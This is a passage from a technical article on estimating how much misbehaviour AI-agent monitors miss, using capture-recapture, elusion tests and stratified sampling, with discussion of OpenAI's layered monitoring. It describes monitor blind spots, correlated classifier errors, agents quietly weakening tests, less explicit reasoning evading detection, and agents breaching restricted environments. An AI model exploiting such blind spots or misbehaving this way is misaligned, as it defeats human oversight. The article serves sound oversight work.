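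Reviewers must confirm the flagged transcripts before the formula is applied. Suppose B, like A, has a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. A flags 10,395 transcripts and B flags 10,295, with about 340 flagged by both, so applying the formula to these raw flags would give an estimate of 315,000 positives.

The Lincoln-Petersen formula also requires the two classifiers to be independent, so that A is no more likely to flag a positive that B has found than one that B has missed. This often fails because some cases are easier to detect than others. Suppose 250 of the 500 positives are obvious and 250 are subtle. Both classifiers flag every obvious case. Of the subtle cases, A flags 150 and B flags 50, with 30 in common, which is the number expected if the classifiers are independent within that group. The totals are still 400 and 300, but both classifiers now flag 280 of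 the same positives. The formula gives 120,000 / 280, or 429 positives, and A's recall appears to be 93%.

When classifiers tend to find the same cases, the overlap is too large, so the estimated number of positives is too low and the estimated recall is too high. Classifiers that specialise in different cases produce the opposite error. If A and B had found only 200 cases in common, the estimated number of positives would be 600 and A's estimated recall would be 67%.

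A confidence interval does not reveal the bias. Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count to correct for small numbers, gives a 95% interval of roughly 421 to 436 positives in the example with 280 common finds. The true number, 500, is far outside this interval because the interval accounts for chance variation in the overlap but assumes independence. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies Chapman's version to 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search flagged 49 of them and a semantic classifier flagged 56, with 30 flagged by both. The estimate is 91, with an interval of 78 to 104. The paper notes that dependence between the two classifiers biases the estimate downward, and it uses the result to diagnose how they fail, not as a total.

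If reviewers can tell obvious cases from subtle ones, they can apply the formula to each group separately. In the example, this gives 250 × 250 / 250 = 250 obvious cases and 150 × 50 / 30 = 250 subtle ones, which is correct. The classifiers then need to be independent only within each group, which is a weaker assumption. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) relies on conditional independence of this kind. But reviewers can only form groups from features they can see in the finds. If the set also contains 1,500 positives that neither classifier can detect, all the counts stay the same and the estimate is still 500.

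### Adding more classifiers

With three or more classifiers, researchers can fit models that allow for some dependence. Suppose a third classifier, C, flags all the obvious cases and 100 of the subtle ones, independently of A and B within that group. Reviewers would then count the following finds:

| Classifiers that found the positive | Number |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 262 |
| A and B only | 18 |
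| A and C only | 48 |
| B and C only | 8 |
| A only | 72 |
| B only | 12 |
| C only | 32 |
| None | unknown (in truth 48) |

One model divides the positives into a group that every classifier flags and a group in which the classifiers work independently. It reproduces all seven known counts exactly and estimates that 48 positives remain, for a total of 500. Another widely used model, called log-linear, assumes that the association between A and B, measured as an odds ratio, is the same among the positives that C finds as among those it misses. This implies

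missed by all = (262 × 72 × 12 × 32) / (18 × 48 × 8) = 1,048,

for a total of 1,500. This model also reproduces all seven counts exactly. On the first model A's recall is 80%, and on the second it is 27%. Nothing in the counts favours either.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that this problem is general. Any estimate of the number of unseen cases depends on an assumption linking them to the seen ones, and that assumption can't be tested with the data. Models that fit the data equally well can therefore give arbitrarily different totals. They conclude that researchers should justify the assumption from what they know about how the lists arose, and should publish no estimate if they can't. For classifiers, that would mean justifying the assumption from how the classifiers work and which text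 they process, since a good fit to the counts doesn't support it.

A more cautious approach is to estimate only a minimum. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, trace this method to a lower bound that Chao derived in 1987. Let f₁ be the number of positives that exactly one classifier finds and f₂ the number that exactly two find. If k classifiers have similar recall, the expected number of positives that all of them miss is at least about

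((k − 1) / k) × f₁² / (2 × f₂).

When many positives are found only once, many others have probably not been found at all. The bound allows for some positives being harder to find than others, provided the classifiers err independently on any given positive. It equals the expected number missed only if all positives are equally easy to find. With two classifiers of unequal recall, it can exceed the number missed. For the original 400, 300 and 240 finds, it gives about 50, although only 40 positives are missing.

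Suppose four classifiers each have a 50% chance of flagging any of 300 easier positives and a 10% chance of flagging any of 200 harder ones. Together they would find about 350, of which about 133 would be flagged by exactly one classifier and 122 by exactly two. Chao's formula gives a minimum of about 54 missed cases, while the actual number is 150. Because this is a minimum for missed cases, it gives a maximum for combined recall of about 87%, compared with a true recall of 70%. A developer can't use this upper bound to show that recall is at least 60%.

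*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) applies a version of Chao's estimator to peer review, treating each reviewer as one search for problems in a paper. A paper's reviewers raised 27 distinct issues between them, 81% of which came from only one reviewer, and the estimated total for a typical paper was about 90. On that estimate, a single reviewer raises about 6% of the issues. The estimate covers only issues that more reviewers of the same kind would eventually raise. Similarly, running one prompted classifier many times can show how inconsistent it is, but can't show how many positives it would never flag.

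### How often language models make the same mistakes

Whether capture-recapture works for transcripts depends largely on how independently language models classify them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even models with different architectures from different companies.

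Their measure does not carry over directly to classifiers that only output yes or no, because two such models always agree when both are wrong. For these classifiers, the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and Kohli calculated that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

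Kohli's results also suggest that sorting cases by difficulty may not solve the problem. He grouped the items by how much the 100 people disagreed and simulated independent models with the same error rates as the real models in each group. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the gap in accuracy between the actual panel and independent voters, or 13.5% with finer groups. The models seem to share weaknesses that human disagreement doesn't reveal, so human reviewers may struggle to form groups within which classifiers' errors are independent.

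The newest models may be worse in this respect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

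The table below applies these correlations to the running example to show how much error they would cause. If A and B have true recalls of 80% and 60%, and their misses have correlation φ, the share of positives that both find is 0.48 + 0.196φ. The true number of positives is 500 in every row.

| Correlation between misses | Common finds | Estimated positives | Estimated recall of A |
|---|---|---|---|
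| 0 | 240 | 500 | 80% |
| 0.07 | 247 | 486 | 82% |
| 0.39 | 278 | 431 | 93% |
| 0.56 | 295 | 407 | 98% |

Hossain and colleagues found the correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones (models that anyone can download). A second classifier of a very different type therefore looks like a better choice than another leading model. This evidence is indirect, because the studies measured errors on sentence pairs and preferences between responses, while the table depends on the correlation between misses on rare positives in long transcripts. Those misses could coincide more often, for instance if a transcript omits evidence that every classifier would need. Flags alone aren't enough to calculate the correlation, because the calculation requires knowing the positives that both classifiers missed.

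### Employee reports as a second detector

A monitor can flag every case that people report and still have unknown recall. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reviewed 99.9% of the company's internal coding agent traffic, including the agents' messages, tool calls and written reasoning. The monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported independently, along with others that nobody had reported. However, OpenAI said it could not confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate (one minus recall) on real traffic.

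Both statements can be true because they concern different sets of cases. Suppose that in the running example employees report 20 positives, and the classifier has flagged all 20. If we treat the employees as classifier B, the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives an estimate of 400 × 20 / 20 = 400 positives. The classifier found 400, so its estimated recall is 100%. The estimate would be the same whether the classifier missed 100 cases or 1,600, as long as employees noticed none of them.

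If the 20 reports were a random sample of all positives, catching every one would be good evidence that the classifier's recall is above 86%, since a classifier with 80% recall would do so only about 1% of the time. But employees report what they happen to notice, which is a bigger weakness than the small number of reports. GovAI makes this criticism of OpenAI's figure, arguing that it reveals little if employees catch only the obvious cases. For example, the user and the monitor will probably both notice an agent that openly deletes someone's files, but both may miss one that quietly weakens a test.

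The comparison still shows that the monitor's recall is higher than the employees', since it found every case they reported and more. It would also have exposed a weakness if the monitor had missed a case obvious enough for people to notice.

OpenAI could make a more systematic comparison using its other monitors. One of its researchers has said that several monitors, including older models, check each agent run. Unlike employees, these monitors examine the subtle cases as well as the obvious ones, although their errors may be correlated for the reasons described by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues. For the most serious behaviours, OpenAI had not detected any real cases of sabotage or scheming (an AI secretly pursuing goals of its own). Without any detections, the Lincoln-Petersen formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no estimate.

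## Random samples of the unflagged transcripts

The simplest valid way to estimate recall is to read a random sample of the transcripts that the classifier did not flag. Reviewers follow four steps:

1. They label every flagged transcript and count the true finds, TP.
2. They draw n transcripts at random from the M unflagged ones.
3. They read those n transcripts and count the missed cases, k.
4. They scale k up to the whole unflagged set, which gives an estimate of M × k / n missed cases.

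Estimated recall is then

recall = TP / (TP + M × k / n).

This is the Begg and Greenes correction for verification bias. A random draw satisfies the correction's assumption because every unflagged transcript is equally likely to be selected.

The random sample has to include transcripts that the classifier never processed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the small share of traffic that OpenAI's coding-agent monitor did not cover came mainly from custom or local setups. Even a gap of 0.1% in a million transcripts leaves out 1,000, twice the number of positives in the running example.

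### What 10,000 readings can show

In the running example, the classifier has 400 true finds and leaves 989,605 transcripts unflagged, 100 of which are missed cases. Reading 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts at five minutes each would take reviewers about 830 hours. That is about 1% of the unflagged set, so they should expect to find about one of the 100 missed cases. By chance, they could find none, one or several, and their estimate of recall depends heavily on how many they find.

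| Missed cases found | Chance of this result | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 100% | at least 57% |
| 1 | 37% | 80% | 42% to 99% |
| 2 | 19% | 67% | 36% to 94% |
| 3 | 6% | 57% | 32% to 87% |

The recall interval for one find runs from 42% to 99% because a single find is compatible with very different elusion rates. If the classifier had missed 551 cases, reviewers would find one or none of them 2.5% of the time, and the classifier's 400 true finds would give a recall of 42%. If it had missed only two or three, reviewers would find at least one about 2.5% of the time, and recall would be 99%.

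The first row is the most misleading. More than a third of the time, reviewers would read 10,000 transcripts, find nothing and estimate a recall of 100% for a classifier that misses a fifth of the positives. They need an upper bound on the elusion rate, and a short calculation provides one. If a share e of the unflagged set consists of missed cases, the chance that n random readings turn up none of them is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e at which this chance falls to 5%:

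(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

For small e, ln(1 − e) is almost exactly −e, so e ≈ 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers read 10,000 transcripts and find no cases, the elusion rate is at most 3 in 10,000, so the unflagged set contains at most 297 missed cases. Recall is therefore at least 400 / 697, or 57%.

Lawyers who search documents for evidence have debated which end of the interval to use. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), a blog post about one such search, recounts the information scientist Gordon Cormack's argument that nobody can be sure of anything about recall without assuming the worst case in the interval. A reviewer who followed his advice would report "at least 57%" after finding no cases in the sample, and "at least 42%" after finding one.

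### How many readings a claim requires

The same reasoning gives the sample size needed to support a particular claim. To show that recall is at least R, reviewers must rule out more than TP × (1 − R) / R missed cases. If they find none, this takes about

n = 3 × M × R / (TP × (1 − R))

readings. In the running example, the numbers are as follows:

| Claim about recall | Readings, if none is a missed case |
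|---|---|
| at least 50% | 7,400 |
| at least 80% | 29,700 |
| at least 90% | 66,800 |
| at least 95% | 141,000 |

The sample size grows steeply because each higher target leaves room for fewer missed cases. It also grows as the behaviour becomes rarer. At a base rate of 0.001%, the classifier would have only eight true finds, so a claim of 80% recall would allow just two missed cases. Ruling out a third would mean reading about 63% of the unflagged set, or some 625,000 transcripts. (The rule of three overstates the number here, because it assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole.)

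A good classifier can easily fail such a test. If true recall is exactly 80%, reviewers who read 29,700 transcripts will find no missed cases only 5% of the time, which is the error rate the bound allows. If true recall is 95%, the classifier has missed 21 cases, and about 47% of the time reviewers will still find at least one of them, so the test will not support the claim of 80% recall.

If reviewers find one instance of the behaviour, they must read about 47,000 transcripts in total to support the claim, and if they find two, about 62,000. But reviewers who keep extending the sample after each find will be wrong too often. A classifier with a true recall of 80% should pass only 5% of the time, and allowing two extensions raises that to about 9%. Reviewers should therefore fix the sample size before they start, and choose one large enough to support the claim even if they find a few instances.

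All these numbers assume that readers recognise every case in the sample that the classifier missed. If a reader catches only a share s of these cases, n readings count as n × s perfect ones, so the required sample grows by a factor of 1 / s. A reader who catches 80% of them needs about 37,000 readings, instead of 29,700, to show that recall is at least 80%. If this reader finds nothing in 10,000 transcripts, the lower bound on recall is 52%, compared with 57% for a perfect reader. This correction assumes that the count of 400 true finds is accurate. That is a little safer than assuming accurate reading of the unflagged set, because readers know to look closely at flagged transcripts.

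### Sampling the whole set instead

Reviewers could also ignore the flags, draw a random sample from all one million transcripts, and calculate the share of positives in the sample that the classifier flagged. They would have to read about 200,000 transcripts to find 100 positives. With that many positives and a true recall of 80%, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 8 points.

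Labelling all the flags and sampling only the unflagged set takes 16% fewer readings than sampling the whole set. To get the same margin of 8 points, reviewers would need about 16 missed cases, which takes 158,000 readings from the unflagged set. The 10,395 flags bring the total to about 169,000. The saving is small because nearly all the uncertainty in recall comes from the missed cases, and both methods find those at the same slow rate. A sample of the whole set can also be used to test other classifiers later, without reading every transcript they flag.

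Both methods give every unflagged transcript the same chance of selection. Stratified sampling can reduce the amount of reading far more by selecting suspicious transcripts at a higher rate and correcting for that afterwards.

### Blair and Maron's lawyers

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports the best-known measurement of missed documents. Blair and Maron tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched documents for combinations of words, on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that lawyers were using to defend a large company in a lawsuit.

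Two of the lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers rated each retrieved document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further searches as they wanted. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. A request was complete only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that he or she believed the search had found that share.

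Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so they judged that a random sample of the whole collection would have to be unmanageably large. (The running example's base rate is forty times lower than 2%.) They instead chose subsets of the unretrieved documents that they expected to be rich in relevant ones and drew random samples from those. The lawyers rated the sampled documents without knowing that they came from outside their search results. Blair and Maron calculated recall for 40 of the 51 requests and used the other 11 to check their sampling and look for bias in the ratings.

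Average recall was 20%, ranging from 2.8% to 78.7% across the requests, and it was 20% or lower in four-fifths of them. Average precision was 79%, so the lawyers saw mostly relevant documents and had little reason to suspect that recall was low. In more than half of the requests, precision was above 80% while recall was no more than 20%.

These recall figures are maximums, because Blair and Maron sampled only some of the unretrieved documents and any relevant ones elsewhere would lower recall further. They acknowledged that they might have found fewer than half of the missed documents. If they had found exactly half, an estimated recall of 20% would fall to about 11%. Sampling only where missed cases seem likely can therefore show that recall is poor, but not that it is good.

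The searches failed mainly because people had used different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about a particular accident, but those involved tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". In another case, the researchers found five different names for one technical device, including "wire warp" and "air truck", and stopped after 40 hours of searching because they had run out of time. For one request, the original search used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that retrieved further relevant documents. Searching AI transcripts for keywords such as "cheat" or "bypass" could miss relevant transcripts for the same reason.

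Earlier experiments had given much better results for full-text search, which Blair and Maron attributed to their smaller collections of fewer than a thousand documents. In a large collection, a common word retrieves thousands of documents, so searchers add words to narrow the results, and each added word excludes some relevant documents. Reliable tests on large collections were also expensive. Blair and Maron's took six months, involved eight people and cost almost half a million dollars. *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) later published more data from the evaluation.

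Gerard Salton, who had run one of the earlier experiments, was the best-known critic. Salton (1986) discussed ways to improve such searches, including shortening words to their stems, adding synonyms and giving some terms more weight than others. According to *How transparent and verifiable is artificial intelligence (AI)*, by the search company Eurospider, much of the dispute concerned the difference between a search that returns a fixed set of documents and one that ranks them. With a ranked list, the lawyers could have read further down to find more of the relevant documents, much as a developer can lower a classifier's threshold. This is a good objection to the claim that full-text search must perform badly, but it doesn't explain why the lawyers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents when Blair and Maron measured 20%.

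Blair and Maron also considered the objection that the queries, not the software, were to blame for the low recall. They compared STAIRS to a lock whose maker leaves customers to find the combination themselves. When lawyers ran five of the searches themselves instead of relying on paralegals, average recall was 15% rather than 11%, but with so few searches the difference was not statistically significant. Whether the software or the query is at fault matters little for estimating recall, because recall depends on both, just as the recall of a prompted language model depends on the model and its prompt.

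### Elusion tests

Lawyers now use trained classifiers for much of this work, and many check them with an elusion test, which estimates the elusion rate from a random sample of the documents the classifier marked irrelevant. Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, a manual for one such product, advises users to keep training a classifier until its elusion rate reaches an acceptable level.

An elusion rate alone is weak evidence of recall, because it also depends on how many positives there were to miss:

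elusion rate = (1 − recall) × positives / unflagged transcripts.

With the running example's 500 positives and 1% false-positive rate, a recall of 80% gives an elusion rate of 0.01%, and a recall of 50% gives 0.025%. Anyone who accepted elusion rates up to 0.1% would approve both classifiers, and even one that flags nothing, which has an elusion rate of 0.05%. As e-Discovery Team noted, elusion falls as recall rises when the base rate is fixed, so the elusion rate can still help to compare classifiers on the same set.

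ACEDS, an association of specialists in legal document search, has published arguments on both sides. Its *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* defends elusion tests for collections in which relevant documents are rare. It argues that sampling the whole collection becomes too burdensome there, while an elusion test is easier to interpret and may require less reading. An elusion test also leaves nearly all the documents that people have already labelled available to train the classifier.

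An elusion rate is easy to bound, as the defence says. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find no cases, the rate is at most 0.1%. But in the running example this still allows 990 missed cases, so recall could be as low as 29%. Because the behaviour is rare, recall is just as hard to establish from an elusion sample as from any other random sample of similar size.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* presents the opposing view, reporting on a 2024 study by Grossman and four colleagues. They compared two ways of estimating recall in a review of 169,000 documents, taken from a collection of more than 300 million. One method used a stratified sample of the documents, and the other used an elusion sample alone. The article lists five instances in which the elusion method gave a recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the stratified sample did. In the instance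 with the largest gap, the two estimates were 91% and 55%. The stratified figures are also estimates, but gaps this large would change a decision about whether to stop searching.

An elusion sample estimates only the number of missed cases. Estimating recall also requires the number of true finds, which comes from labelling the flagged transcripts, or at least a random sample of them. Without that labelling, the recall figure can be wrong even if the elusion sample is valid. If someone in the running example counted all 10,395 flags as true finds and estimated 100 missed cases, recall would appear to be 99%, even if many of the flags were false positives.

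### Missed cases that come in clusters

Missed cases often come in groups, because one faulty tool or badly written task can produce the same misbehaviour many times. This matters most when reviewers sample whole groups of transcripts. They may want to do this when several agents worked on one project, since a single agent's transcript can be hard to judge without the others.

Suppose that reviewers read 10,000 unflagged transcripts by drawing 500 projects with 20 transcripts each. If every project consists either entirely of missed cases or entirely of harmless transcripts, the first transcript from a project reveals what the other 19 are, so the sample is worth only 500 independent readings. If reviewers found no missed cases, they could conclude by the rule of three only that the elusion rate is at most 0.6% and recall is at least 6%, instead of the 57% that 10,000 independent readings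 would support. The 100 missed cases would all lie in five of about 49,500 projects, and 95% of the time the sample would include none of those five.

Real groups are usually less uniform. The standard adjustment divides the number of readings by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of transcripts in each group and ρ measures how alike they are. It is 0 if transcripts in a group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always have the same label. With groups of 20, even a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 2.9. The 10,000 readings are then worth about 3,400, and finding nothing shows a recall of at least about 32%. The adjustment is only approximate when there are so few finds.

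Drawing transcripts one at a time avoids this loss. Clusters then don't make the estimate for the set itself any less accurate, because every missed case still has the same chance of selection. But they do make it riskier to apply that estimate to another set. The earlier example had 300 positives from one large incident and 200 isolated cases. A classifier that flags all 300 and half of the isolated cases has a recall of 80%, but in a month without such an incident, its recall would be only 50%. The first month contained 500 positives but only one large incident, so it provides little evidence of how well the classifier would detect the next one.

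### Estimates that go out of date

Recall also changes when the monitored model changes. In its account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI warns that evidence from one generation of models may not be enough for the next, and that changes in users and tasks make models hard to compare. It also notes that a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its intention to cheat. A classifier that relies on written reasoning could therefore lose recall when a less explicit model replaces a more explicit one.

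A new version of the classifier has the same effect on an old estimate. According to Diario TI (2026), OpenAI's monitors detected significantly more cases when they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol than on two other versions of GPT-5.6, partly because the company had optimised the prompt for Sol. Anyone reporting a recall estimate should therefore give the period it covers, the models that produced the transcripts, and the version of the classifier.

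This conflicts with the need for large samples. OpenAI notes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, but a developer may replace the model in the meantime. Suppose the running example's million transcripts arrive evenly over ten weeks, and reviewers read 1,000 unflagged ones each week and find no missed cases. If a new model took over after week eight, only 2,000 of the 10,000 transcripts they read came from it. The elusion rate for the new model is then at most 0.15%, so the classifier could have missed up to 297 cases among that model's 198,000 unflagged transcripts. If a fifth of the classifier's true finds, or 80, also came from the new model, the classifier's recall on that model's transcripts could be as low as 21%.

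Pooling all ten weeks still gives a correct bound of 57% for the whole period. But to apply that bound to the new model, the developer would have to assume that the classifier works equally well on both models, and the sample is too small to check this.

### OpenAI's random 5%

OpenAI has built a random sample of unflagged traffic into its monitoring. The system it described in October 2026 spends little computation on most traffic and more on whatever looks suspicious. Diario TI and NDTV Profit describe its four layers:

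- **Layer 0** consists of the activation probes.
- **Layer 1** is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use.
- **Layer 2** is an agent that reconstructs the case. It can read the monitored agent's full history and run code in isolation. One version looks for security incidents that need intervention, and another for behaviour worth studying.
- **Layer 3** compares the transcript with network records and other system data before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI uses it for sensitive work.

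The probes send everything they flag to layer 1. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the unflagged traffic there, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

Some of the most sensitive traffic skips the probe stage. Frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which the newest models learn by trial and reward, go straight to layer 1, as does all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Layer 1 checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system as a whole covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most uses of models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

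For traffic that does pass through the probes, the random 5% can be used to estimate the probes' recall. Suppose the running example's classifier is the probe layer. A 5% sample of its unflagged set is about 49,500 transcripts, which should contain five of the 100 missed cases. If layer 1 identified all five and raised no false alarms, each would represent 20 missed cases, and the estimated recall would be 80%, with an interval of about 63% to 93%. This is far more precise than an estimate from 10,000 human readings, because using a language model as the reader allows a larger sample.

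People would still need to check what layer 1 flags in the sample. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless transcripts, it would produce about 49 false alarms along with the five missed cases. Counting all 54 or so as missed cases, each multiplied by 20, would lower the probes' estimated recall to about 27%. Checking them by hand would take only a few hours.

The result is the probes' recall relative to layer 1, meaning the share of the positives layer 1 can recognise that the probes also flag. It equals the probes' true recall only if layer 1 is as likely to recognise a positive they missed as one they flagged. If layer 1 recognises 90% of both, it would confirm 360 of the 400 true finds and the sample would imply 90 missed cases, so estimated recall would be 360 / 450, which is still 80%. If it recognised only half of the positives the probes missed, the estimate would rise to 360 /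 410, or 88%. As with any two overlapping classifiers, positives that neither layer recognises would not affect the estimate.

The sample doesn't estimate the whole system's recall, because it can't reveal cases that layer 1 or a later layer wrongly dismisses. It also doesn't cover the reinforcement learning runs and Codex traffic that skip the probes. Neither Diario TI nor NDTV Profit mentions a similar random sample of the cases layer 1 dismisses.

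OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its ways of evaluating the system, alongside tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Individual successes are public. The Tribune reports, for example, that in September 2026 the monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the live internet, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But Diario TI notes that OpenAI's account gives no figures for detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate recall from it. Estimating recall for the traffic that skips the probes would require people to read a random sample of what layer 1 had cleared, and the rule of three would set the sample size.

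## Stratified samples and sampling weights

Reviewers who sample the unflagged set at random spend nearly all their time on transcripts with very low classifier scores. If most missed cases score just below the threshold, reviewers can find more of them for the same effort by reading more transcripts with scores in that range. To do this, they divide the set into strata, usually by score, sample each stratum at its own rate, and correct for the different rates when they calculate recall.

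### Weighted counts

The correction uses sampling weights. A transcript's sampling weight is one divided by its chance of selection, which is also the number of transcripts it stands for. If reviewers read 2,000 of the 40,000 transcripts in a stratum, each transcript has a 1 in 20 chance of selection and a weight of 20. If they read a whole stratum, each has a weight of 1. Estimated recall is then

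recall = (total weight of sampled positives that the classifier flagged) / (total weight of all sampled positives).

The numerator and denominator of this fraction are Horvitz-Thompson estimates (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952). Each is correct on average, whatever the sampling rates, as long as every transcript has some chance of selection. For example, a positive with a 1 in 20 chance adds 20 to the total in one sample out of 20 and nothing in the others, which averages out at 1. Positives with no chance of selection never add anything. Blair and Maron's sample had this gap, which is why their recall figures were maximums.

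The ratio of the two totals is slightly biased even though each total is correct on average. In the running example, with a simple random sample of 10,000 unflagged transcripts, estimated recall averages about 83%, although true recall is 80%. The bias shrinks as reviewers find more missed cases.

### Ten thousand readings in two strata

In the running example, suppose that 80 of the 100 missed cases are among the 40,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores, just below the threshold, and the other 20 are among the remaining 949,605. Reviewers again read all the flagged transcripts, but split their other 10,000 readings between 2,000 near-threshold transcripts and 8,000 low-score ones. Each near-threshold transcript in the sample then has a weight of 20, and each low-score one has a weight of about 119.

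Reviewers should expect to find about four missed cases near the threshold and 0.17 in the low-score stratum. Some possible results are as follows:

| Near-threshold finds | Low-score finds | Estimated missed cases | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 40 | 91% |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 83% |
| 6 | 0 | 120 | 77% |
| 4 | 1 | 199 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 317 | 56% |

Reviewers find nothing in the low-score stratum about 84% of the time. When that happens and they find four cases near the threshold, they estimate a recall of 83%. A fifth case near the threshold would lower the estimate by 3 points, to 80%, but a single case in the low-score stratum would lower it by 17, to 67%.

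Stratifying makes the estimated number of missed cases more precise here. Each missed case with weight w adds about w − 1 to the variance of the estimate. In a simple random sample of 10,000, all 100 missed cases have a weight of about 99, so the variance is 100 × 98 = 9,800 and the standard deviation is 99. In the stratified sample, 80 missed cases have a weight of 20 and the other 20 have a weight of about 119, so the variance is 80 × 19 + 20 × 118 = 3,880 and the standard deviation is 62. Reviewers would need to read a simple random sample of about 25,000 transcripts to get the same standard deviation.

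This gain depends on how well the scores predict where the missed cases lie. If the missed cases were spread evenly over the unflagged set, only four of the 100 would lie near the threshold. The same split of 2,000 and 8,000 readings would then give a standard deviation of 107, slightly higher than a simple random sample would give.

Even with informative scores, the low-score stratum limits the lower bound reviewers can put on recall. If they read 8,000 low-score transcripts and find no missed cases, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 356 missed cases in that stratum. If they also read all 40,000 near-threshold transcripts and find 80 missed cases, they can conclude only that recall is at least 400 / (400 + 80 + 356), or 48%. To raise this bound to 70%, they would need to read about 31,000 low-score transcripts without finding a missed case. About half the time, they would find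 at least one of the 20 missed cases there and fall short of 70%.

Reading low-score transcripts is still worthwhile because it can reveal a very poor classifier. In the low-recall scenario described earlier, where 1,500 extra missed cases score close to zero, reading 8,000 low-score transcripts would turn up about 13 missed cases. The estimate would then be close to the true recall of 20%.

Standard confidence intervals can understate this uncertainty. The usual formula estimates the variance from the cases reviewers found, so a stratum where they found none adds nothing to it. With four cases found near the threshold and none below, the formula gives a recall interval of about 72% to 99%. Bootstrapping the labelled transcripts has the same flaw, because resampling can never produce a positive in a stratum where reviewers found none.

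A more cautious method calculates a separate upper bound for each stratum. To get 95% confidence overall, reviewers can use a 97.5% bound for each, which allows about 205 missed cases in the stratum near the threshold and 438 in the one below it. Recall is then at least 400 / 1,043, or 38%. This limit is somewhat too pessimistic, since both strata are unlikely to be at their bounds together. It is close to the 42% lower limit from a simple random sample with one find, so stratifying makes the typical estimate more accurate but does little to improve the lower limit.

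### Dividing the readings

The best division of readings between strata is known as Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It takes three steps:

1. Estimate the share of positives in each stratum, p, from earlier searches or a small pilot sample.
2. Multiply the number of transcripts in each stratum by √(p × (1 − p)).
3. Divide the readings in proportion to the results.

In the running example, this gives 40,000 × √0.002 = 1,789 for the near-threshold stratum and 949,605 × √0.0000211 = 4,358 for the low-score one. About 29% of the readings, or 2,900, should therefore go to the near-threshold stratum. The standard deviation would then be 61, hardly better than the 62 from splitting the readings 2,000 and 8,000. A rough guess at the shares is usually good enough.

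Because of the square root, Neyman allocation samples the near-threshold stratum at only about ten times the rate of the low-score stratum, even though a near-threshold transcript is about 95 times as likely to be a missed case. A reviewer who sampled it at 95 times the rate would find more missed cases but get a worse estimate.

The same reasoning applies to the flagged set. In the example, an error in the number of true finds affects estimated recall only a quarter as much as an equal error in the number of missed cases. Reviewers who can read 20,395 transcripts in total would therefore do better to read about 1,500 flagged transcripts, 5,500 near-threshold ones and 13,400 low-score ones. Compared with reading all 10,395 flagged transcripts, this would reduce the standard deviation of estimated recall from roughly 10 percentage points to 7. A team that has to act on every true find will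 still need to read all the flagged transcripts.

A study can also check too few unflagged passages. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) used a language model to match passages from online platforms' terms and conditions to categories of rule. One annotator checked 60 passages that the model had assigned to a category and 15 that it had not. The annotator agreed that 37 of the 60 belonged to some category and found no missed cases among the 15, so recall in the sample was 100%. Ranucci and colleagues warn that 15 passages are too few to infer much about recall.

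None of the 15 unmatched passages sampled was a missed case, but up to 18% of all unmatched passages still could be. Recall could therefore be as low as 77% if the unmatched set were as large as the matched set, or 25% if it were ten times as large.

### A simulation with informative scores

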